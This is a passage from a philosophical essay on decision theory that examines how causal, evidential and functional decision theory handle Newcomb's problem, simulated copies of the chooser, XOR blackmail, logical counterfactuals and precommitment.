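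Both rules lead to one-boxing here, but they can lead to different choices if the prize is smaller. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, while two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that one-boxing gains $166.67, but a halfer who follows CDT calculates that it loses $125 and so takes both boxes, even though this is the worse plan. The thirder's calculation agrees with the ex ante one because it weights each position by how often the agent is in it. There are on average 1.5 versions of you per game, so a gain of $166.67 per version is $250 per game, which equals the ex ante difference.

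This gives followers of CDT a reason to hope that thirders are right, but it doesn't show that they are. An experimenter might recruit between 1 and 20 people from a large pool, with every number equally likely. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning* argues that if you find yourself among the recruits, you should consider 20 recruits 20 times as likely as one. Thirders reason similarly about copies. A halfer can reply that nobody drew you from a pool, because you were certain to face the boxes however the coin landed.

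Aaronson describes a puzzle, adapted from Nick Bostrom, that is a problem for both sides. An experimenter flips a coin while you are unconscious. If it lands heads, a thousand copies of you wake up in identical white rooms. If it lands tails, only you wake up, also in a white room. A thirder would be a thousand times as confident of heads as of tails, which seems absurd to many people. Now suppose 999 of the thousand rooms are blue, and you wake up in a white one. Anyone who said 50/50 in the original case must now be about a thousand times as confident of tails as of heads, because after heads you would almost certainly have woken up in a blue room. Many people find this just as hard to accept, but it is inconsistent to answer 50/50 in both cases.

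Halfers and thirders no longer disagree if the number of copies doesn't depend on chance. Neal mentions a predictor that runs a very accurate simulation but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If a quarter of the time the assistant does the opposite of what the simulation indicates, the predictor is again 75% accurate. It always runs one simulation, so both say your chance of being the simulation is one half. One-boxing as the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, so the expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $500,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500. Your chance of being the simulation can therefore differ between two predictors with the same accuracy.

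### Three simulations and a majority vote

If a single simulation is unreliable, the predictor could run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what happens with three. He assumes that the simulations differ only through deliberate randomizing. The original and all three simulations each one-box independently with probability p.

At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the original's expected payoff is

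1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The average payoff is exactly $1,000,000 if p is 1, but it is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when p is about 0.99983. Taking both boxes about one time in 6,000 earns an average of 17 cents from the transparent box. It costs only 8 cents from the opaque box, because the predictor leaves that box empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes.

A participant in the middle of deliberating reaches the same answer. With three simulations and one original, the chance of being the original is 1/4, and one-boxing then costs $1,000. The chance of being a simulation is 3/4, but your choice affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

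−1/4 × 1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero when p is 0.99983. Taking both boxes looks better if p is slightly higher, and taking one box looks better if p is slightly lower, so a participant who drifts away from this value has a reason to move back. EDT gives the same result because Neal assumes that the probability you settle on is evidence about the other versions of you, but the outcome of your random draw is not.

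Neal uses the eight cents to argue against the common idea that you and your simulated copies are one person who must make a single choice. If every version chose the same way, nobody could receive more than $1,000,000. The extra money comes from games in which the original takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

Neal's formula also implies that when there are several simulations, the chance that you are one of them doesn't guarantee that CDT will recommend one-boxing. The recommendation depends on what you expect the other versions of you to do. Suppose you are sure that every version of you takes both boxes, so that p is 0. If you are a simulation, switching to one box gains nothing because it can't change the majority. If you are the original, you lose $1,000 by switching. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, and you go home with $1,000.

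### Which predictors the approach covers

Cooper and colleagues ask how generally self-locating beliefs can make CDT agree with the best plan. Their setting covers predictors, twins and anything else whose behavior is linked to the agent's. In the simplest case, a policy is the probability that the agent takes each act. A dependence function gives the probabilities of the predictor's acts for each policy the agent might have. For the 75% predictor, the probability of a full box is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes.

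They begin with cases in which every link runs through exact copies. The agent's beliefs there follow Generalised Thirding, which extends the thirder's rule to any number of positions:

credence in being at a position = (expected number of times the position occurs) / (expected number of times you face the decision at all)

CDT then allows a policy if no other act looks better to an agent who is unsure where it is and expects to follow the policy everywhere else. Such a policy is called ratifiable. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, under these rules, CDT always allows the best ex ante policy.

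Neal's three simulations show why this works. The original's expected payoff rises with p at a rate of 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000. A participant calculates the gain from one-boxing as 1,500,000p(1 − p) − 250, exactly a quarter of that rate, because there are four versions of the participant. In general, CDT combined with Generalised Thirding favors an act exactly when shifting the policy slightly toward that act would raise the ex ante payoff. No such shift helps at the best policy, so CDT gives no reason to depart from it.

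But there may be other policies that no slight shift would improve, and CDT allows those too. Always taking both boxes is one of them in Neal's case. Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who each decide whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea loses 2 units of utility by cooperating and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7. CDT allows her to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Of all her possible policies, 0.88 is the best and 0.36 is the worst. CDT allows 0.36 because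 someone who expects to follow that policy sees no gain in cooperating with a slightly higher or lower probability.

To apply this method, one has to describe the predictor as running simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact description exists only if the probability of each of the predictor's acts is a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. The 75% predictor meets this condition, since the probability of a full box is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) and the probability of an empty box is 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p).

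A predictor that relies on simulations can't fill the box with probability exactly 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent picks a given one of the two options. It would always have to fill the box for an agent who decides by a fair coin toss, and never for an agent who is certain to act one way. However many simulations it runs, all its simulations of the coin-tosser might make the same choice. The predictor then can't tell the coin-tosser from an agent who is certain, so it can't treat the two differently every time.

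The method can be extended by approximation to continuous dependence functions, where small changes in the agent's policy never cause sudden jumps in the predictor's behavior. The predictor could run many simulations, measure how often they one-box, and respond as if that frequency were the agent's exact probability. As the number of simulations grows, the predictor's responses get arbitrarily close to the true function, and some of the policies that CDT allows approach the best one.

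If the dependence function is also differentiable (it has a well-defined slope everywhere), the agent doesn't need a limit. Its model only has to be accurate about the effects of small changes in its policy, because CDT's comparison depends only on those effects. Cooper and colleagues also offer a version without simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding. Roughly, it bases the agent's credence in being some part of the world on how fast that part's behavior changes as the agent's policy changes. In each version for differentiable functions, CDT allows the best policy.

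The result fails when the predictor's response can jump suddenly. Suppose a predictor measures the exact probability p with which you will one-box. It measures twice and fills the opaque box if at least one measurement is exactly 1. The best policy is to one-box with certainty, which pays $1,000,000, while any other policy pays at most $1,000. Now suppose you expect to follow the best policy. If you are the original, switching to both boxes gains $1,000. If you are somehow one of the measurements, changing your result makes no difference, because the other measurement is enough to fill the box. So CDT recommends taking both boxes as long as you have any credence in being the original. With a continuous predictor, the best policy would be to one-box with probability slightly below 1, at the point where the extra money from the transparent box balances the extra risk of an empty opaque box.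 There is no such point here, because the opaque box is empty whenever p is below 1.

Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems like this, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make CDT allow the best policy. They count a theory as reasonable if, under it, you give some credence to being any exact copy of you that might exist, believe that your choice makes that copy's choice more likely, and give no credence to positions that never occur if you follow your policy. Their positive results also require each random choice to be independent of the others once the policies are fixed.

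### If the simulation isn't conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of you is conscious, which many people doubt. If the simulation has no experiences, you can infer from your own experiences that you are the original. Neal thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that uses statistical categories and take both boxes.

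But at the usual payoffs, a follower of CDT would have to be very sure of this to justify taking both boxes. If you are a halfer and think there is only a 1% chance that the simulation is conscious, your credence in being the simulation is 0.5%, and your expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $4,005. So even a confident skeptic about conscious computers should take one box. If the prize in the opaque box were only $10,000, a skeptic with the same credence should take both.

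Consciousness also raises the question of how to count copies. Neal asks whether an artificial intelligence and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, are two conscious beings or one. Someone who says two must then decide whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also produces two. A thirder needs an answer to calculate an exact credence, though the answer will rarely matter when the threshold is 0.1%.

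The argument also requires that you can't tell whether you are real or simulated. Aaronson points out that pinching yourself wouldn't prove you are real, because the simulation would do the same. A predictor has its own reason to prevent any noticeable difference. If participants knew that simulated rooms were blue and real rooms were white, a follower of CDT who cared about the original would take one box in a blue room and both in a white room. The predictor would wrongly forecast one-boxing, and the original would collect $1,001,000.

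### If the simulation doesn't care about the original

The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the simulation chooses, so the simulation never gets to spend any money. If the simulation cares only about what happens to itself, its choice doesn't affect anything it wants. You should then decide as if you were the original, so CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" at this instant, and not about very similar people, would have no reason to care about their own future. This last point is not conclusive, because your future self will remember and live with what you do now, while the original will never remember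 anything the simulation did. Someone could care about that connection without caring about mere similarity.

Still, the argument works even if the simulation cares less about the original than the original does about itself. If you think you are equally likely to be either one, one-boxing is the better choice as long as the simulation values a dollar for the original at more than a thousandth of what the original values it. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning* also suggests a case where selfishness doesn't come up because you had always planned to give the money to charity, which benefits in the same way whether you are the original or the simulation.

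When a commenter on Aaronson's blog raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson replied that the goal is still to maximize the earnings of the real you. This assumption is a fair way to set up a problem about money. But the usual statement that the agent "cares only about money" doesn't specify whose money, because the ordinary version has only one agent to receive it.

### If the predictor doesn't simulate you

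Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must simulate you. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether the names of a summer camp, a counselor and a snack you remember have an odd number of letters in total. To predict your choice even then, a predictor would have to be able to predict everything else about you. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in a large class. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behavior, so by his definition any such predictor contains another you.

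A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any other part. You could, but most people won't, and the predictor only needs to be right about what they actually do. The commenter added that if Aaronson's simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you knew and accepted it. The more people the argument persuaded, the less reason a predictor would then have to simulate them. Someone who accepted the argument and knew that the predictor had only checked for this would have no reason to think they were a simulation, so under CDT they should take both boxes.

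CDT's recommendation therefore depends on how the predictor works, and accuracy matters only as evidence of the method. If you don't know the method, even a small suspicion of simulation can be enough for CDT to recommend taking one box. A 1% chance that the predictor runs one conscious simulation of you gives the same 0.5% credence as before, and the same gain of $4,005. If you know that the predictor used library records or your genes, CDT recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

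To extend the argument to predictors that run no simulation, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything you expect to act exactly as you do. You would then believe that you might be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind" even if the demon merely reasons about you, and the argument would no longer require consciousness. But it is hard to see what it would mean to believe that you might be part of someone else's reasoning. The argument may also be circular. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs that justify the policy with the highest expected payoff given that the agent follows it, which is EDT's standard. By that standard, one-boxing is the best policy even when the forecast is based on the agent's genes, although nothing the agent does after birth can affect such a forecast. A causal decision theorist who rejects the standard has no independent reason to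 adopt beliefs chosen to meet it.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. In FDT's argument, the agent knows that it is the original and treats its choice as determining both what it does and what the predictor forecasts.

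## Choosing the output of a decision procedure

FDT treats a choice as the result of a computation that can happen in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6,288 + 1,048 into each, both will show 7,336 unless one malfunctions, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ.

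According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". In Newcomb's problem, one instance is in the agent's head and another is in whatever the predictor used to make its forecast.

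### Dependence on a shared computation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, the scribe would have written something different if the calculator had shown a different result.

A coincidental match between two calculators doesn't mean that one would be different if the other were. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Their outputs can be linked without a shared history, since two civilizations that never met could both build machines that add correctly.

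This lets FDT treat predictors and lesions differently. A predictor that models the agent's reasoning computes, at least approximately, what the agent's procedure will output, while Susan's lesion does not. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, a combination that neither CDT nor the simple form of EDT recommends.

### The formula

An agent following FDT has a model of the world that includes mathematical facts as well as physical ones. One of its variables, F(x), stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure when the agent has observed x. The agent then decides as follows:

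1. It draws a graph with arrows from F(x) to everything that depends on it.
2. It sets F(x) to one of the available acts.
3. It recalculates everything downstream of F(x) and leaves the rest of the model alone.
4. It works out the expected utility of the result.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other act, and outputs the act with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, with O for each possible outcome,

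W(a) = Σ P(O | do(F(x) = a)) × U(O)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and stands for steps 2 and 3. CDT has nearly the same formula, except that the agent intervenes on its physical act instead of on F(x). In Newcomb's problem, the two graphs contain these arrows:

- CDT: act → payoff, and forecast → box → payoff
- FDT: output → act → payoff, and output → forecast → box → payoff

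A predictor might be 99% accurate because it has a good model of the agent's procedure. Under FDT, setting the procedure's output to "one box" then gives a 99% chance of a full box, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives a 1% chance of a full box, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT gives the same two figures. If the predictor had relied on a gene instead, the forecast would not depend on the procedure's output, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

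A follower of FDT accepts premise 1 of the dominance argument, that the choice has no causal influence on the boxes, so FDT doesn't involve any belief in backward causation. They reject premise 4, which allows dominance reasoning whenever causal influence is absent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every theory of this kind has its own notion of dominance, which depends on what the theory holds fixed. If we hold fixed the link between the procedure and the forecast, two-boxing no longer dominates.

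Under FDT, an agent who is sure of being a one-boxer, and so 99% sure that the box is full, still has no reason to take the extra $1,000 at the last moment. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that its procedure outputs "both boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the second player is the first player's psychological twin and reasons in exactly the same way. The table shows what the first player receives.

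| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. He illustrated this by giving each player a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box that holds $1 million only if the other player takes just their own opaque box.

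CDT recommends defecting and EDT recommends cooperating, for the same reasons they disagree about the boxes. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both players run the same procedure. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", each player gets $1,000,000, and if it outputs "defect", each gets $1,000.

Lewis thought it was rational to defect even against a replica. The blog post *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes two robots that both reason as Lewis did and are enemies, so nobody can attribute cooperation to altruism. After both have defected, the blogger tells one of them that it made a mistake, because if it had cooperated, the other would have too. The robot replies that the other would have defected regardless, so it would only have hurt itself by cooperating.

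Lewis's general theory of counterfactuals fits this reply. Roughly, you work out what would have happened if you had acted differently by keeping the past as it was and supposing a small break in the laws of nature just before the act. A small break inside one robot leaves the other unchanged.

A defender of FDT can object that the robots would then no longer be replicas, though the problem says that they are. Lewis could accept this, because he was comparing the payoffs of two acts with everything outside the agent's causal influence held fixed, not predicting that replicas will ever choose differently. Both sides agree that two of Lewis's robots will leave with $1,000 each and two FDT robots with $1,000,000 each. They disagree about a counterfactual conditional, and transhumanist_atom_understander doubts that we can settle this the way we settle disagreements about facts.

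### XOR blackmail

So far, FDT has agreed with EDT whenever a predictor or twin computes the agent's choice. They part in a case called XOR blackmail, which has the same structure as the story of the trading program and the honest researcher. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".)

You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether you would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or you will pay. You receive the letter, which explains all this. Should you pay?

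Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor's forecasts are always right.

| What you do if you get the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing | $10,000 |

EDT compares only the two cells in which the letter arrives. Payers lose $1,000 there and refusers lose $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying, as it does for the trading program. FDT compares the two rows, because the output of your procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether you have termites. The expected loss from refusing is $990 lower, so FDT recommends it.

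Paying doesn't prevent termites, although a defender of EDT can point out that everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, and everyone who gets it and refuses has termites. In a group of 1,000 people disposed to pay, 10 have termites and the other 990 each get the letter and pay $1,000. In a group of the same size disposed to refuse, 10 also have termites, but nobody pays.

EDT still recommends paying if the predictor is only 99% accurate. In that case, half of the refusers who get a letter have termites, compared with about one in 10,000 of the payers who get one, so the expected loss given the letter is about $1,100 for payers and $500,000 for refusers.

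Causal decision theorists complain that EDT confuses good news with good choices, a mistake often called "managing the news". This complaint has more force here than in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that FDT also recommends one-boxing, but without managing the news as EDT does, so recommending one-boxing doesn't by itself show that EDT is mistaken.

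CDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Suppose someone with termites refuses, and we ask what would have happened if they had paid. A follower of CDT will answer that they would still have received the letter, would still have termites and would be $1,000 poorer. That scenario contradicts the assumption that the predictor never errs. A follower of FDT will answer that the letter would never have come.

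A follower of FDT gives this answer while holding the letter, reasoning as if they had not yet seen the evidence. The same reasoning leads to FDT's most disputed recommendation, that an agent should accept a guaranteed loss in a case called Bomb.

### Supposing the impossible

Suppose an agent's procedure is deterministic and outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem. That output is a mathematical fact, so the statement that the procedure outputs "both boxes" is false in every possible situation, just as 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159 is. But to follow FDT, the agent has to work out how much money it would get if that statement were true.

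A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Philosophers call any counterfactual that starts from something impossible a "counterpossible". The usual theories of counterfactuals don't help with counterpossibles. Under these theories, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the conditional is trivially true whatever B is. If the agent's decision procedure in fact outputs taking one box, it would be true that the agent would get $1,000 by taking both boxes, and also true that it would get $1 billion.

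Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to formalize a decision theory that uses counterpossibles, one based on graphs and the other on a search for proofs. The proof-based approach can go wrong because anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that has already proved that it won't take both boxes can also prove that if it takes both, it will get nothing, or that it will get a billion dollars.

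The blog post *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026) describes a delivery robot that guarantees the shortest route and then takes an hour. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes, but the robot claims it would have taken six hours. The robot is deterministic and took the other route, so there is no observation to check its claim against. An agent with strange enough beliefs about the options it rejects can make any choice look best.

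Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. But those mathematicians don't know whether it is impossible, while a follower of FDT has to evaluate two-boxing even when it is certain that it will one-box. Pearl showed how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to do the same for FDT graphs. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

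### Not knowing which procedure you run

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never have to suppose anything impossible. His argument depends on two ways of reading the phrase "my decision procedure". If 7 won a lottery, the winning number could have been even, although 7 itself could not have been. Similarly, a particular function could not have had a different output, but you could have run a different function. If "my decision procedure" means whichever function you run, it could have had a different output.

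Kocurek thinks this reading suits nearly all people, who don't know what function their brains compute. It also seems to give the recommendations that supporters of FDT want. If you had run a procedure that outputs "both boxes", a reliable predictor would have examined that procedure and left the box empty.

However, Kocurek's reading doesn't support everything that Yudkowsky and Soares want from FDT. Suppose a distant civilization has independently arrived at your decision procedure, and you face one of its members in a prisoner's dilemma. If you had run a different procedure, they would still have run theirs, so on this reading their choice doesn't depend on yours and you should defect. On Yudkowsky and Soares's reading, you should cooperate because you are both computing the same function.

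Kocurek also accepts that some agents need counterpossibles because they are certain which function they run and would remain certain even while supposing that its output was different. He mentions people who have had years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and decision theorists who are wholly convinced by one theory. The most realistic candidates may be artificial agents that can read their own source code, and researchers developed FDT with such agents in mind.

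Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for these agents, and he lists several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible situations to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. He also answers a worry from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If you suppose that A and not-A are both true, each seems to get a probability of 1, but the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses two meanings of "not". The theorist describing the agent can use the ordinary "not", which obeys the rules of probability, while the agent's "not" means something else within the supposition.

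On the account Kocurek favors, we suppose something impossible by temporarily reinterpreting our words. The agent looks for interpretations under which "my procedure outputs both boxes" is true, and checks what else is true under them. Kocurek grants that only some interpretations are reasonable and that this varies with context. Which ones are reasonable matters a great deal for FDT, because the forecast changes along with the choice if the reinterpretation covers the procedure everywhere, but not if it covers only what happens in the agent's head. Choosing between these interpretations means settling the original dispute between FDT and CDT.

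### A logical "do" operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 post, tries to define the operator directly. It starts from an ambiguity that doesn't arise in ordinary causal reasoning. To carry out do(act = a) in a causal graph, you cut the arrows leading into the act and then condition on the act. You never have to forget any observations, because whatever the act affects is still in the future. In a logical graph, however, you may already have observed something that depends on your procedure.

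The post's main example is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. When he decides whether to pay, he can already see that he is in town, and his being there depends on whether his procedure outputs "pay". There are therefore four possible definitions.

| | Keep what you have observed downstream | Forget what you have observed downstream |
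|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Does not pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Does not pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

The two definitions in the right-hand column also agree about the termite letter. The letter depends on the output, so under both definitions the agent forgets that it arrived, and without the letter there is no correlation between paying and termites. They disagree about a case in which you find a mathematical proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep you alive. You should burn it if you leave the incoming arrows in place, but not if you cut them. The post leaves open which definition is better.

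Someone also has to draw the graph, and the post proposes starting with an intuitive guess and checking it against patterns of probability, as statisticians do with causal graphs. For instance, if one fact explains the correlation between two others, that correlation should disappear once the first fact is known. But an agent that already knows the facts has no uncertainty to analyze, so it would have to go back to its earlier beliefs or use a substitute for probability, such as the length of proofs. Two facts would then count as related if proving them together takes less work than proving them separately. A commenter objected that this can detect only positive relationships, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

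Even complete information about probabilities may not determine the directions of the arrows. If "my procedure outputs one box" and "the box is full" are nearly always true together, the arrow between them could point either way. According to the post, real graphs contain many other variables, which will usually reveal the direction.

Cases like Sleeping Beauty add another complication. A thirder who wakes up considers tails twice as likely as heads, and FDT also credits a choice with its effects on both of the awakenings that follow tails. Together, these give betting odds of 4 to 1 in favor of tails, when the right odds are 2 to 1. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She would calculate an expected gain of 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, but she would actually lose an average of 50 cents per experiment. To prevent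 this, the post has the agent never update its probabilities on what it observes, which its author considers unfortunate.

### Whether the counterfactuals exist

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2026) argues that FDT is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalize it, because it needs "computational logical counterfactuals", which she thinks do not exist. These are claims about what would follow if a particular program did something it does not do, for example if it returned 4 on some input when it actually returns 5. She objects to the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, not to every theory related to it.

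Taylor assumes a consistent mathematical theory that can prove what any program returns, if it returns anything. Standard arithmetic is strong enough for this. If a program returns 5, the theory proves it. Adding the assumption that it returns 4 produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including every statement about what is in the box. To conclude only some of these statements, we have to choose which parts of arithmetic to give up, and arithmetic doesn't determine that choice.

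I think this is a strong objection to the claim that every program has a single correct logical counterfactual. It is less damaging to FDT's recommendations in the standard cases, and FDT's supporters have several replies.

One view is that the agent's suppositions don't have to describe anything real. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to reach a decision and then throws away. But this doesn't explain why one set of notes is better than another. Experiments provide an answer for causal graphs, and something similar is possible for predictors. One could give a predictor a thousand different programs and see whether its forecasts follow their outputs. This tests what happens when the program changes, so it supports Kocurek's reading and involves nothing impossible.

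In a more modest reply published by MIRI, Soares accepts that there is no general account of these dependencies but says that many simple cases are manageable without one. If the predictor runs the agent's code, we can replace the output wherever that code runs. It is harder to know what to replace when the predictor reasons about the code without running it.

The agent could instead use ordinary conditional probabilities while it is still unsure what its procedure will output. This avoids Taylor's objection, but it is a form of EDT. It offers no guidance about an option that the agent is already certain it won't take, and it can recommend burning the $10.

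Programs can also cooperate without evaluating counterfactuals. transhumanist_atom_understander's *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026) describes a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain by defecting.

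CDT can depend on impossible suppositions too. In an example from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone runs three exact simulations of a deterministic agent, each of which may press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of them press it, and loses $1 if exactly one does. A follower of CDT who expects the others not to press won't press either, to avoid losing the dollar. But identical deterministic copies can't choose differently, so it is impossible for exactly one of them to press. It is odd to give up $1,000 to avoid a penalty that one knows will never be imposed, though a causal decision theorist can correctly answer that the supposition at least has a clear meaning, since one can imagine a fault in a single machine.

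### How similar the model must be

FDT also requires a way to tell when two processes count as the same computation. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge that a full statement of the theory would need accounts of both algorithmic similarity and logical counterfactuals.

The strictest standard would require the predictor's model to give the same output as the agent for every possible input. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* points out that there is no general method for determining whether two arbitrary programs meet this standard. It is also much stricter than necessary. A predictor that knows only whether you accept the dominance argument has a very incomplete model of you, but the model will predict your choice correctly if your choice depends on that, though it won't help if you decide by counting the letters in the name of a summer camp.

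When the similarity is uncertain or partial, you have to estimate how much the forecast depends on your output. At the usual payoffs, FDT recommends one-boxing if changing your output from "both boxes" to "one box" would raise the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. So a 1% chance that the predictor has an accurate model of your procedure is enough, even if its forecast is otherwise unrelated to your reasoning.

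The distinction between dependence and accuracy matters more when the prize is smaller. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full. The predictor has a 20% chance of using a perfect model of your procedure, and otherwise predicts from your genes, a method that is right 68.75% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6875 = 75%, so EDT favors one-boxing by $250. FDT counts only the 20% chance that the prediction depends on your procedure. One-boxing then gains 0.2 × $2,500 = $500 from the opaque box and gives up $1,000, so FDT recommends taking both boxes.

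FDT's advice about a statistical predictor can depend on how many people in the data reason as you do, which you are unlikely to know. In Neal's group B, 55% of people one-box. Suppose the predictor forecasts that everyone in a group will do what most of its members do, and that 10% of group B reason exactly as you do, and so take one box when you do. If your shared procedure output "both boxes", the share of one-boxers would fall to 45% and the predictor would leave the box empty for everyone in the group. The forecast therefore depends on your procedure, by the definition of subjunctive dependence, even though the predictor only counts choices and does not model anyone's thoughts.

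Two agents can also run the same procedure on different information. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical deterministic agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. When the agents all have the same information, they must act alike. They each lose $1 if they volunteer and get nothing if they don't, so they should not volunteer.

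If each agent has a serial number, an agent that intervenes on F(x), its output given its own number, may regard the other 999 outputs as separate facts that its choice doesn't affect. loops believes that such agents would never volunteer, so they would all get nothing. An agent that chooses a whole policy can do better. For example, if the policy is that number 1 volunteers and the rest do not, the average payoff is about $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version of FDT, in which the agent sets the entire function from observations to acts. But 1,000 policies are equally good, one for each possible volunteer, and their formula doesn't specify how to break the tie.

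## Committing before the prediction and after it

FDT gives an agent a reason to take one box while standing in front of both. CDT doesn't, but a follower of CDT who hears about the game early enough can still get the million by committing to one-boxing in advance. As Schwarz points out in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, nobody disputes that an agent who can commit before the prediction should do so. Philosophers disagree about whether agents who get the chance too late, or never get it, should act as if they had committed in time.

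### What counts as a precommitment

You can precommit to a later choice by removing an option, for example by paying a friend to carry off the transparent box. You can also change the payoffs, for example by signing a contract that fines you $2,000 for taking both boxes. Or you can change yourself, so that when the time comes you take one box without reconsidering. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses the word "binding" for a step that irrevocably settles what the agent will do.

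An intention is weaker than this, because you can drop it. It can still be useful if nothing tempts you to drop it. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. If he starts out intending to say "1" every time, he has no reason to abandon that intention. But a follower of CDT who merely intends to one-box will expect to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes instead.

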